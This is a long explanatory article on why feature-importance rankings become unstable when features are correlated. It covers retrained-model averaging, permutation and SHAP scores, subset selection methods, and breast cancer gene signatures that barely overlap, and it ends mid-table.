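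In a random forest, an early split in one tree doesn't affect the next tree. If two features are equally likely to be chosen for each of 100 independent splits, each is chosen about 50 times, give or take 5, and the relative difference shrinks as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio that approaches 1, but they did not test the lasso or forest ratios experimentally. Masking can still favour one feature if its splits are consistently slightly better.

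### Loans and 77 public datasets

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so a different top feature after retraining can change the reason an applicant receives. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and found the top reason for each of 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43 percent of them, the top reason depended on the model.

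Their other financial examples were less dramatic. They suggest that income and debt-to-income ratio might swap places in about half of retrained credit models, but in their simulation the order flipped only 8 percent of the time, even with a correlation of 0.99. In a German credit dataset, the pair that flipped was job type and telephone ownership, neither of them among the four most important features. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but no correlated pair was unstable. Age was about three times as important as length of credit history, so retraining didn't reverse their order.

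Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common instability is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable |
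|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| **All** | **77** | **52 (68%)** |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the total is 56 to 77 percent. *The Attribution Impossibility* opens by stating that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of the datasets, but the survey counted a dataset even if the only flip was between two features near the bottom of the ranking.

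Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative figure, because with 20 models the rule has only a 32 percent chance of flagging a pair that truly flips in 10 percent of models. But the rule can also overcount, because a pair that flips in just 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of being flagged. If a dataset has 50 such pairs and they behave independently, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one is flagged. This may explain part of the steep rise with the number of features.

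### What the proof checker verified

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. Lean verified 305 theorems and lemmas, including the impossibility theorem, which assumes only that models with opposite orders exist.

Lean also checks the ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), but the proof assumes the split counts and assumes that scores are proportional to them. Lean can't verify that XGBoost behaves this way. In the tumour models, the SHAP importance per split was far from constant, with a standard deviation of 35 percent of the mean for trees with one split and 66 percent at depth 6. Caraker and colleagues therefore describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Their result for random forests is an informal argument without a Lean proof.

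Checking the theory also exposed mistakes in it, including an early assumption that each correlated feature is the first mover equally often in any collection of models. In a collection of identical models, the same feature is always the first mover, so Caraker and colleagues made this balance an explicit condition.

### Averaging over retrained models

Their repair is to train many models independently, compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and average the results. They call the method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The standard deviation of the averaged difference between two features is σ/√M, where M is the number of models. To keep the chance of reversing the true average order to 5 percent, the analyst needs

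M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)².

This gives 3 models when Δ equals σ and 11 when Δ is half of σ. For worst perimeter and worst area, it gives about 120. Caraker and colleagues generally recommend at least 25 models, but the order of this pair still flipped 30 percent of the time with 25. They report no flips with 50, but they trained only 50 models in total, so they had no second average to compare with the first. By their formula, a new set of 50 would reverse the order about 14 percent of the time.

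If two features are interchangeable, training more models won't settle their order, because the averaged difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. A tie can mean that the features are equally important or that the analyst trained too few models. Worst perimeter and worst area, for example, would typically be tied with 25 models but not with 200.

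The full version of DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, drops the less accurate ones, and selects up to 30 that use the features differently. In the companion paper, this took about 3.2 times as long as training 30 models and keeping the best. On the tumour data, it raised the average rank correlation between repeated runs from 0.38 to 0.93. Averaging over models that differed only in their seeds reached 0.86, and matched the full version on simulated data with linear effects.

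An ordinary random forest reached 0.92 on the tumour data without any retraining. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, as the forests in the five-feature regression showed.

### Explaining the model in use

A rejected applicant has usually dealt with one model, not 25. Suppose the lender's model relies on salary and ignores bonuses, while other models trained on the same data do the reverse. The averaged ranking would rate salary and bonuses equally. An applicant who negotiated a larger bonus because of that ranking would still be rejected. For this applicant, a faithful account of the lender's model is more useful than a stable account of many models. That account doesn't have to stay the same after retraining, because retraining produces a different model.

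Caraker and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the theorem is about the set of good models, and that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. In the companion paper, they consider it legitimate for the feature a model uses to get a high score and the copy it ignores to get a low one, and they recommend using DASH as a check and reporting the averaged ranking beside the deployed model's own.

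They also argue that a fairness audit based on one model is no better than a coin flip when a proxy for a protected trait is correlated with an equally important feature. That is true if the auditor wants to know what the training procedure tends to produce. But whether the lender's current model responds to postcode depends only on that model. Retraining with another seed might produce a model that responds to income instead. The first audit would still be correct about the first model, but the lender would need a new audit after each retraining.

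Accepting scores that change with retraining doesn't guarantee a reliable account of any one model, however. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, even without retraining, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for moderately rich types of model.

### Importance across all good models

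Fisher, Rudin and Dominici had earlier proposed reporting how much a feature's importance varies instead of averaging it. They find the lowest and highest importance that the feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. If we allow only models with no negative weights, the weight on each of the bakery's two identical thermometers can be anything from 0 to 2 minutes per degree. Each range shows that a model can predict well without that thermometer, but the two ranges together don't show that the model needs at least one of them.

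Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep that information by treating each model's importance scores as a point with one coordinate per feature. The points for all the good models form a cloud. The thermometers' weights would always add up to 2, so their points would lie along a line, and a reader could see that one thermometer can replace the other.

A Rashomon set can include models that the usual training procedure would rarely or never produce, so its ranges may be wider than the variation between seeds. The ranges also depend on the choice of ε and on the rows in the dataset. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly et al., 2023) addresses the dependence on the data by resampling the rows many times, finding the good models for each sample, and combining their scores into a distribution for each feature. As with DASH, the result describes many models, but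 it also shows how much they differ, which an average alone does not show.

Finding all the good models is feasible only for some types of model, such as small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the importance ranking from the best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 good trees, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset. With the best 100 trees instead of one, it rose to 0.89 and 0.64.

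## Removing correlated features one at a time

Averaging over retrained models leaves every feature in the table, but many analysts prefer to delete features until the model is small enough to read. This also saves computation and measurement costs. When features are correlated, however, which ones remain depends on how the search ranks them and the order in which it removes them.

### How the searches work

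A table with 30 features has more than a billion possible subsets, so an analyst can't train a model on each one. Subset searches instead add or remove one feature at a time.

Forward selection starts with no features. It trains a separate model on each feature and keeps the one with the lowest error. It then tries adding each remaining feature to that one, keeps the best pair, and continues adding features this way until the error stops falling. A run that adds all 30 features in a set of 30 trains 465 models.

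Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes the one the model can most easily do without. The direct version retrains the model without each feature in turn. A cheaper version removes whichever feature has the lowest importance score. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, compare two ways of doing this. With a fixed ranking, the steps are:

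1. Train a forest on all the features and rank them by importance.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked feature.
3. Train a new forest on the remaining features and record its error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always following the original ranking.

Recursive feature elimination, which Isabelle Guyon and colleagues first proposed for support vector machines, recomputes the ranking from the newest forest before each removal.

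Both procedures produce a series of shrinking feature sets, each with an error. The analyst can choose the set with the lowest error, or a smaller one that does nearly as well. The recorded error of the chosen set tends to be too low, because the search favours sets that happen to fit the rows used to compare them. Estimating its error fairly requires rows that were not used in the search.

### Why correlated features rank low

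Gregorutti and colleagues rank features by permutation importance, the rise in error when the analyst shuffles one feature's column. In a forest, each tree makes this comparison on the rows left out of its own training sample, and the score is the average over the trees. If f is the best possible prediction and the error is squared, the score that the forest estimates is

I(j) = E[(Y − f(X with feature j shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²],

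where E stands for the average over the population. When the features and the outcome are jointly normal, f is linear, and the score becomes 2α²Var(X_j), where α is the feature's coefficient. The 2 appears because the original and shuffled values are independent draws, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance.

Now take two features with variance 1, a correlation of c with each other, and the same covariance τ with the outcome. Each has a coefficient of τ/(1 + c), so

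I = 2(τ/(1 + c))².

Suppose τ = 0.6, c = 0.9 and the outcome has variance 1. Each twin then scores about 0.20. A third feature, independent of both twins and with a covariance of 0.4 with the outcome, scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. It ranks first even though it explains only 16 percent of the outcome's variance on its own, while either twin explains 36 percent.

A fixed ranking therefore removes one twin, then the other, and leaves the weakest of the three features. Recursive elimination also removes a twin first, but the remaining twin's score then rises to 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, so the procedure removes the third feature next. Both procedures reach the best two-feature model, which combines a twin with the third feature and explains 52 percent of the variance, and they differ only in the last removal.

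Even when the scores are recomputed, chance variation in the forest determines which twin survives, because their true scores are equal. A table with thousands of correlated features can have many equally good subsets. Recomputing helps only if the search removes few enough features at a time. If the search had removed the two lowest-ranked features together to save time, it would have lost both twins before updating their scores.

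The scores fall further as the group of correlated features grows. For p features that all have a correlation of c with each other, Gregorutti and colleagues derive

I = 2(τ/(1 − c + pc))².

The table keeps τ at 0.6 and c at 0.9.

| Features in the group | Score of each | Variance explained by the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 39% |
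| 10 | 0.009 | 40% |

With ten features in the group, each ranks below an independent feature that explains 1 percent of the variance, which would score 0.02. Negative correlation raises the scores instead. Two features that each have a covariance of 0.4 with the target score 0.32 each when they are independent and 1.28 each when their correlation is −0.5.

Permutation importance falls with correlation under this formula but rose in Altmann's simulation because the two examples hold different quantities constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix the covariance with the outcome, so the coefficients have to shrink as the correlation rises. Altmann fixed the coefficients, so the score 2α²Var(X_j) would stay the same for a perfectly fitted model. The rise in the simulation therefore reflects the forest's imperfect fit.

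### Retraining instead of shuffling

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that a reliable importance score requires training at least one more model, or modelling how the features depend on each other. One option is to retrain without the feature. Another is to retrain with its column shuffled, which makes the feature useless but keeps the number of columns the same.

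Dropping a feature from a linear model and retraining raises the error by the feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. Each twin has a squared coefficient of 0.10, and the other twin predicts 81 percent of its variance, so dropping one twin raises the error by only 0.019. Dropping the third feature raises it by 0.16. Retraining avoids impossible inputs, but it puts the twins even further behind the third feature than shuffling did.

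Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect. The most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of features together and retrain the model. Removing both correlated features raises the error by 0.38, which an analyst could not work out from the scores for removing each one alone.

They also compared the rankings on hourly bicycle rentals, which a random forest predicted from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining and low when they retrained, presumably because other features contain much of the same information. They warn that an analyst who selects features using the ranking without retraining might keep temperature and leave out the year, which could harm the later analysis.

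Restricting the shuffling is an alternative to retraining. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. The conversion keeps the new values within the range of the data. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. The resulting score measures the information that only the shuffled feature contains. Each twin would score about 0.04, compared with 0.20 under ordinary shuffling, so an analyst who wants to know whether the pair matters still has to score the two together.

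### Simulations and satellite images

Gregorutti and colleagues compared fixed and recursive elimination on five kinds of simulated data, with 100 repetitions of each. The table shows the average error on separate test data, with the recursive result first. The first four rows give the share of wrong classifications, and the last gives the squared error for an outcome with variance 1.

| Simulated data | Lowest-error model | Model with five features |
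|---|---|---|
| Six relevant features with weak correlations | 0.029 and 0.025 | 0.028 and 0.025 |
| Three large groups, one of them irrelevant | 0.098 and 0.098 | 0.115 and 0.187 |
| Four correlated groups and ten independent features | 0.154 and 0.159 | 0.207 and 0.270 |
| Twenty groups with one true cause in each | 0.418 and 0.410 | 0.462 and 0.461 |
| Six correlated groups of two sizes (regression) | 0.489 and 0.489 | 0.681 and 0.778 |

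The lowest errors are almost the same, so recomputing the ranking makes little difference to prediction accuracy, but it can shorten the list of features. With the three large groups, recursive elimination reached its lowest error with fewer than 20 features, while the fixed ranking needed about 60.

With only five features, recursive elimination did clearly better than the fixed ranking in three of the five simulations. It did slightly worse when the correlations were weak, so the results don't support Gregorutti and colleagues' conclusion that its error is always smaller for small models. In that same simulation, though, its error with two features was 4 percent, against 23 percent for the fixed ranking. In the simulation with twenty groups, neither procedure predicted well.

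The regression simulation shows the effect of group size most directly. All the relevant features had the same covariance with the outcome, but some belonged to groups of five and others to groups of 15. By the formula, a feature in a small group scores almost nine times as high as one in a large group, so the fixed ranking selected mainly from the small groups and too few from the large ones.

They then tested both procedures on satellite images, where the task was to identify the type of land in a pixel, such as red soil or a cotton crop. The 36 features gave the brightness of that pixel and its eight neighbours in four bands of light, and the nine values within a band were strongly correlated. With five features, the error was 13 percent for recursive elimination and 48 percent for the fixed ranking.

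In all 100 runs, the fixed ranking left all nine features of one band out of the first ten it selected. Recursive elimination kept the central pixel's value for that band among its first ten in 54 runs. However, an earlier comparison by Vladimir Svetnik and colleagues favoured the fixed ranking on a different real dataset, so recursive elimination isn't always better.

SHAP values can also guide the removals. Plechta, in *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, removed features with low SHAP-based scores from three datasets and found that the order of the lower-ranked features often changed as others were removed, which is a reason to recompute the scores along the way. On the company bankruptcy dataset, accuracy was 96.7 percent with 95 features and 96.5 percent with one. This small difference may be weak evidence of redundancy, because bankruptcies are rare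 and a model that never predicted bankruptcy might score almost as well. A search can't distinguish useful features from useless ones if removing either hardly changes the measured error.

### Where a search starts

The first step of forward selection tries each feature alone, so it ranks them by first-in importance. The first step of backward elimination with retraining ranks them by last-in importance. Each search then follows one order, whereas the Shapley rule averages over all possible orders. The table shows these scores for the twins and the independent third feature.

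| Score | Each twin | Third feature |
|---|---|---|
| First-in | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Shapley | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Permutation | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Last-in | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Suppose the analyst can keep only two features. The two with the highest first-in or Shapley importance are the twins, which together explain 38 percent of the variance. Forward selection starts with one twin, then adds the third feature because the other twin would add only 2 percentage points. This pair explains 52 percent. A score that divides credit sensibly can still be a poor guide to selection, because it doesn't change as the analyst chooses features.

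Forward selection can fail when features work only in combination. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent. A third feature, Q, is a stand-in for Z. The scores below are shares of the variance of Z × W when Q and Z have a correlation of 0.8.

| Score | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last-in | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
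| Shapley | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

No feature improves the prediction by itself, so forward selection has no basis for its first choice and may stop immediately. Backward elimination correctly removes Q first. Q still has a positive Shapley score because it helps when W is available and Z isn't.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) proposes changing the Shapley rule so that redundant features score zero. It illustrates the problem with a chain of causes, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y. X₁ has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with variance 1. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to the prediction of Y. The table shows how much of Y's variance each feature explains when it is added to the model, for every order of adding the features.

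| Order of arrival | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley)** | **0.33** | **0.83** | **1.83** |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

The minimum keeps only X₃, which is right for prediction but not for finding ways to change Y, since X₁ and X₂ also affect Y.

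MinShap relies on null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The minimum is then zero exactly when the feature's last-in importance is zero. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition from two causal assumptions, that the outcome does not affect any feature and that no effects cancel or disappear by coincidence.

The condition can fail when a cause is missing from the table. Suppose the bakery records a thermometer's reading and its known calibration error, but not the true temperature. The calibration error alone is uninformative about the dough, so its minimum is zero, yet subtracting it from the reading improves the prediction. The two switches for one lamp also fail the condition, since neither is informative alone. The condition holds for two exact copies of a feature, but each copy has a minimum of zero,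 so MinShap would discard both.

In practice, the method trains models along a random sample of orders and keeps a feature if its smallest estimated gain passes a statistical threshold. Zheng and Raskutti tested it with boosted trees on data simulated from four formulas, with 20 features and 3,000 rows. It selected the relevant features more accurately than three alternatives: leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the lasso, and a test of whether a feature and the outcome remain correlated after subtracting what the other features predict for each. Across repeated simulations, its selections overlapped by an average of 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. For two of the formulas, the lasso made the same selections every time, but they were inaccurate.

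Much of LOCO's disadvantage came from relying on one pass through the data. Zheng and Raskutti also ran it on many random halves of the rows and kept the features it selected in at least 80 percent of the runs. LOCO then performed about as well as MinShap on three of the four formulas, though it took much longer.

MinShap did worse than LOCO when there were few rows or many relevant features. With 1,000 rows, sampling more orders made it miss more relevant features, because each extra order is another chance for an unluckily low estimate. For these situations, Zheng and Raskutti offer versions that don't require a feature to pass in every order.

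On real data, the smaller selections sometimes reduced accuracy. With random forests, MinShap chose the same three of 11 measurements for predicting red wine quality in all five rounds of cross-validation, and the error was practically the same as with LOCO's less consistent choices. For California house prices, MinShap kept only latitude, longitude and median income. The squared error was 0.346, compared with 0.320 for LOCO's seven features, so some of the features MinShap discarded were still useful to the forest.

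### When no feature seems to matter

*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, uses the same tumour data as Caraker and colleagues' retraining experiments. A random forest classifies about 97 percent of the test tumours correctly, but shuffling any one of the 30 features lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points. Judging by these scores, the model doesn't seem to need any of its inputs.

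The forest must be using some of them. When one measurement of size is wrong, the trees that split on other measurements of size still vote correctly. The example therefore groups the features before scoring them:

1. Compute the rank correlation between every pair of features.
2. Cluster the features so that strongly correlated ones fall together.
3. Choose a cut-off and keep one feature from each cluster.
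4. Retrain the forest and compute permutation importance again.

The new forest is also about 97 percent accurate, and the features it uses no longer have close substitutes. But the procedure involves two arbitrary choices. The analyst picks the cut-off by looking at a diagram of the clusters, and the code keeps whichever member of each cluster comes first in the table, regardless of which predicts best or costs least to measure. Clustering also misses redundancy that involves several features at once, because a feature can equal the sum of ten others and still have only a moderate correlation with each.

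### Keeping every relevant feature

The searches described so far look for a small set of features that predicts well, so they aim to leave out redundant features. A biologist who wants to know which genes are associated with a disease may want all of them, including those that duplicate each other. This aim is called all-relevant selection.

Boruta, the best-known method, adds a shuffled copy of every column to the table and trains a random forest. Because shuffling destroys any link with the outcome, the copies show how high a useless feature can score by luck. Boruta repeats this many times and counts how often each real feature scores higher than the best copy, then confirms the feature, rejects it or leaves it undecided. Later versions use other importance scores, including SHAP values.

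Correlation can still hide relevant features from these methods, because their comparisons are only as reliable as the scores they use. *Is collinearity harmful?*, from the Python package ARFS, shows this with Leshy, the package's version of Boruta. The demonstration uses the tumour data with three added columns, two of them random numbers. The table shows how many features Leshy confirmed with boosted trees.

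| Importance score | All 33 features | 15 features left after filtering out correlated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 4 |
| SHAP | 13 | 8 |

With permutation importance, Leshy confirmed only worst perimeter and worst concave points. With SHAP values, it also confirmed worst radius and worst area, which are nearly the same measurement as worst perimeter. It confirmed no random columns with either score. These are single runs, but the difference is expected because shuffling one of several near-copies does little harm to the model's predictions, while SHAP divides the credit among the copies.

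ARFS recommends filtering out correlated features first, which makes the scores less variable but partly defeats the purpose of an all-relevant search. The filter removed worst radius, worst perimeter and worst area before Leshy could test them, so the eight confirmed features can't be a complete list of the relevant ones.

### Does the type of model matter?

All these scores depend on a model that can detect the relationships in the data. In a paper published in November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared six types of model on simulated data for which they could calculate the correct scores. Two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, were tabular foundation models, the kind of pretrained network that Olsen and Christensen used to estimate conditional SHAP values. The other four were three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net.

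The study covered 48 combinations of sample size, number of features, correlation and formula, with 50 simulated datasets for each. In some correlated pairs, both features contributed equally to the outcome, while in others one feature was only a proxy for the other and did not appear in the formula.

The foundation models did best on first-in importance. For a nonlinear formula, TabPFN-3 identified 94 percent of the features with a positive score and TabICLv2 identified 91 percent, compared with 77 to 85 percent for the boosted trees. Each method selected as many features as truly had positive scores. On last-in importance, the foundation models ranked features somewhat better than the boosted trees but identified the relevant ones about equally well. Both kinds of model performed similarly on Shapley importance, though Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could test this with only ten features because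 of the computation required.

Strong correlation produced an exception. With 1,000 rows, 50 features, correlations of 0.9 and an outcome calculated only from products of features, TabPFN-3 identified 67 percent of the features with positive last-in importance and TabICLv2 57 percent, while the boosted trees averaged 75 percent. The elastic net did well when the formula was linear and poorly when it involved products, which a linear model can't represent.

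The advantage in first-in importance may come partly from how the researchers set up the comparison. They tuned each boosted-tree model once, on all the features, and reused those settings for single-feature models, which can then easily overfit. When every true first-in score was zero, the absolute values of the boosted trees' estimates summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 times for TabICLv2. Forward selection has the same weakness if analysts don't retune the model as they add features. The data were also all normally distributed, which real tables seldom are.

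### The smaller model is a different model

If a search finds an accurate model that doesn't use a feature, that doesn't show that the original model ignored it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that LOCO compares separately fitted models instead of holding the original one fixed. Suppose the bakery's model puts all its weight on the left thermometer. Retraining without that column gives a model that uses the right thermometer and predicts equally well, so the left one scores zero. Yet if the left thermometer broke, the original model's predictions would go wrong. Likewise, a lender might predict defaults just as well after retraining without postcode, even though the original model rejected an applicant because of their postcode.

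If the lender or the bakery adopts the smaller model, its scores describe the model in use, but each remaining feature also stands in for the ones the search removed. In the tumour example, a high score for the one feature kept from a cluster may reflect information that the whole cluster shares. Listing the removed features beside it would keep readers from concluding that those features are unrelated to the disease.

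## Breast cancer gene lists that barely overlap

The few features that a subset search keeps are not necessarily the ones that matter. For years, cancer researchers assumed otherwise about lists of genes that predict whether a tumour will spread. Several of the lists predicted reasonably well but had very few genes in common, and later studies explained why in unusual detail.

### Thousands of genes, dozens of patients

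When a gene is active, the cell copies it into messenger RNA. A microarray, a chip covered with thousands of DNA probes, measures how much of each RNA a tissue sample contains. The results form a table with a row for each patient and a column for each gene. The values in many columns rise and fall together, partly because a dividing cell switches on large numbers of genes at once.

A prognostic signature is a set of genes whose activity predicts the course of a disease. Doctors hoped that signatures would spare patients chemotherapy they didn't need. In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues measured the activity of about 25,000 genes in breast tumours. Using data from 78 patients, they ranked the genes by their correlation with whether the cancer spread within five years, and built a classifier from the top 70. They tested it on 19 more patients, and a later study confirmed that it predicted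 survival in a group of 295 patients. In *Gene-expression profiles to predict distant metastasis of lymph-node-negative primary breast cancer* (2005), Wang, Klijn and colleagues derived a different 76-gene signature from 115 tumours.

Other groups' lists were just as different. One list of 456 genes shared only 17 with a list of 231 from van 't Veer's group, and only two with a third group's list. The groups had studied different patients with different chips and different statistics, and any of these differences could have caused the small overlap.

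### Eight lists from one dataset

In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ruled out those explanations by using only van 't Veer's data and method. They kept 96 patients and the 5,852 genes whose activity varied most clearly. They ranked the genes on 77 patients, then built one classifier from the genes ranked 1 to 70, another from those ranked 71 to 140, and so on. Seven of the later classifiers predicted as well as the first, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770.

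They repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the patients. In more than 70 percent of them, at least one lower-ranked set did as well as the top 70. (With only 19 test patients, a single extra mistake changes the error rate by 5 percentage points, so "as well as" is a loose standard.)

The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were sampled. Any two groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 patients have at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared 34 genes on average. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew patients with replacement, to imitate recruiting new groups, the overlap fell to 12 genes.

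The ranking is unstable because many genes have similar correlations with the outcome and 77 patients are too few to separate them. The standard error of a correlation r measured on n patients is roughly

(1 − r²) ÷ √n.

For a true correlation of 0.4 and 77 patients, the standard error is about 0.1, which matches the noise that Ein-Dor and colleagues measured. The best genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.38, and the errors in their estimates are independent, a study of 77 patients would rank them in the wrong order 44 percent of the time. A study of 3,000 patients would still do so 18 percent of the time.

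Some genes outside the top 70 have well-known roles in cancer. The oncogene NRAS ranked 260th, and IL-6, which helps tumour cells survive, ranked 502nd. A laboratory looking for drug targets only among the top 70 would have missed both.

### How many patients a stable list needs

Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalysed the seven largest published studies that used microarrays to predict cancer outcomes. Each original study had relied on one training set and one validation set, whereas Michiels and colleagues drew many at random. The selected genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. In five of the seven studies, the signatures also classified patients no better than chance, so there is little point in interpreting the genes in them.

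In the commentary *Microarrays and molecular research*, Ioannidis (2005) joked that the other two studies "barely beat horoscopes". He called for validation by completely independent teams and for studies totaling several thousand patients, about a hundred times the usual number.

The following year, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated a similar figure in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*. They estimated that two breast cancer lists would typically share half their genes only if each came from several thousand patients.

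In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) pooled eight breast cancer datasets, with 1,372 usable patients, to check this against real data. Kim repeatedly drew random groups of patients and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group. On average, two lists shared 1.3 percent of their genes with 100 patients per group and 16.6 percent with 600. Kim considers this consistent with the 2006 method, which predicted a 20 percent overlap with 500 to 800 patients. But two groups of 600 drawn from the same pool share about 260 patients, so lists from groups with no patients in common would probably overlap less.

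The predictions became consistent with far fewer patients than the gene lists did. Classifiers trained on different groups of 100 patients agreed on 83 percent of new patients, and with groups of 300 they agreed on 95 percent. But classifiers that agreed could still be wrong. Kim's best classifiers, trained on 500 patients, were wrong about 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

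van Vliet, Reyal and colleagues (2008), in *Pooling breast cancer datasets has a synergetic effect on classification performance*, also found that combining datasets made signatures more stable and improved their predictions.

### Signatures made of random genes

Many researchers used gene signatures to argue that a biological mechanism matters in human cancer. They found genes whose activity changed with the mechanism in mice or cell cultures, then showed that those genes predicted survival in patients. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument with gene sets unrelated to cancer. One set came from blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another from the brains of mice that other mice had bullied, and a third from skin cells at different places on the body. All three were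 statistically significant predictors of survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

They then compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. To score a set, they combined its genes into the weighted sum that varied most between patients, split the patients at the median of that sum, and compared survival between the two halves. Only 18 of the 47 signatures did better than 95 percent of their random sets (the paper's abstract implies 19). Eleven did worse than the median random set. More than 90 percent of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors of survival, and so were 26 percent of single genes.

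So a significant p-value shows almost nothing about a particular signature. The usual test checks only whether the signature has any association at all, when it should compare the signature with other genes from the same tumours.

Most of the shared signal comes from proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Venet and colleagues identified the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissues most closely followed that of PCNA, which encodes a protein involved in copying DNA. They used the median activity of these genes as each tumour's proliferation index, which correlated significantly with 58 percent of all genes measured. When they subtracted from each gene's activity the part that the index predicted, most published signatures lost nearly all their connection with survival, though a few remained strong predictors. Shuffling the index among patients before the subtraction had no such effect,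 so the subtraction hadn't simply damaged the data.

Large random sets predict well because combining many weak signals cancels their separate noise. Suppose each gene has a correlation of r with proliferation and the genes have nothing else in common. The average of k genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²)/k).

With r = 0.2, the correlation is 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100. None of the genes needs a role in cell division, so deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature doesn't remove the signal. When Venet and colleagues deleted them from a stem-cell signature, the remaining genes were still far more correlated with proliferation than genes in general.

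*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a 2013 paper, disputes the comparison. It points out that the three odd gene sets had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tried them on only one group of patients. It also argues that real signatures must predict in a specified direction, whereas the random sets could count in either direction, and that a random set should fail in a new group of patients.

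Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison on a second group of patients, where a smaller share of the published signatures, about 30 percent, beat the best 5 percent of random gene sets. A random set that tracks proliferation should also predict survival in new patients, because proliferation predicts survival there too. Replication in a second group can therefore rule out luck, but it doesn't show that a signature captures more than this shared signal.

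Random sets don't do this well in every cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2014) describes a test of more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted outcomes in all three of the first patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth. That test was much stricter than requiring a significant result in one group, so the contrast with breast cancer is smaller than it looks.

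### Two interchangeable genes

More patients would reduce the noise in the rankings, but several equally good lists might remain. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, explain this using Markov boundaries. A Markov boundary of an outcome is a set of features whose values, once known, leave no other feature with any information to add about the outcome, and no smaller subset of it would be enough. An outcome can have several Markov boundaries.

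Here is an example adapted from theirs. Gene A is off, low or high, each in a third of patients. Gene B is high exactly when A is high, and otherwise it is off or low at random. Gene C is on in half of patients, independently of the other two. The risk of relapse is 10 percent, plus 40 percentage points if A is high and another 20 if C is on.

| Genes known | Share of the outcome's variance explained |
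|---|---|
| C | 4.5% |
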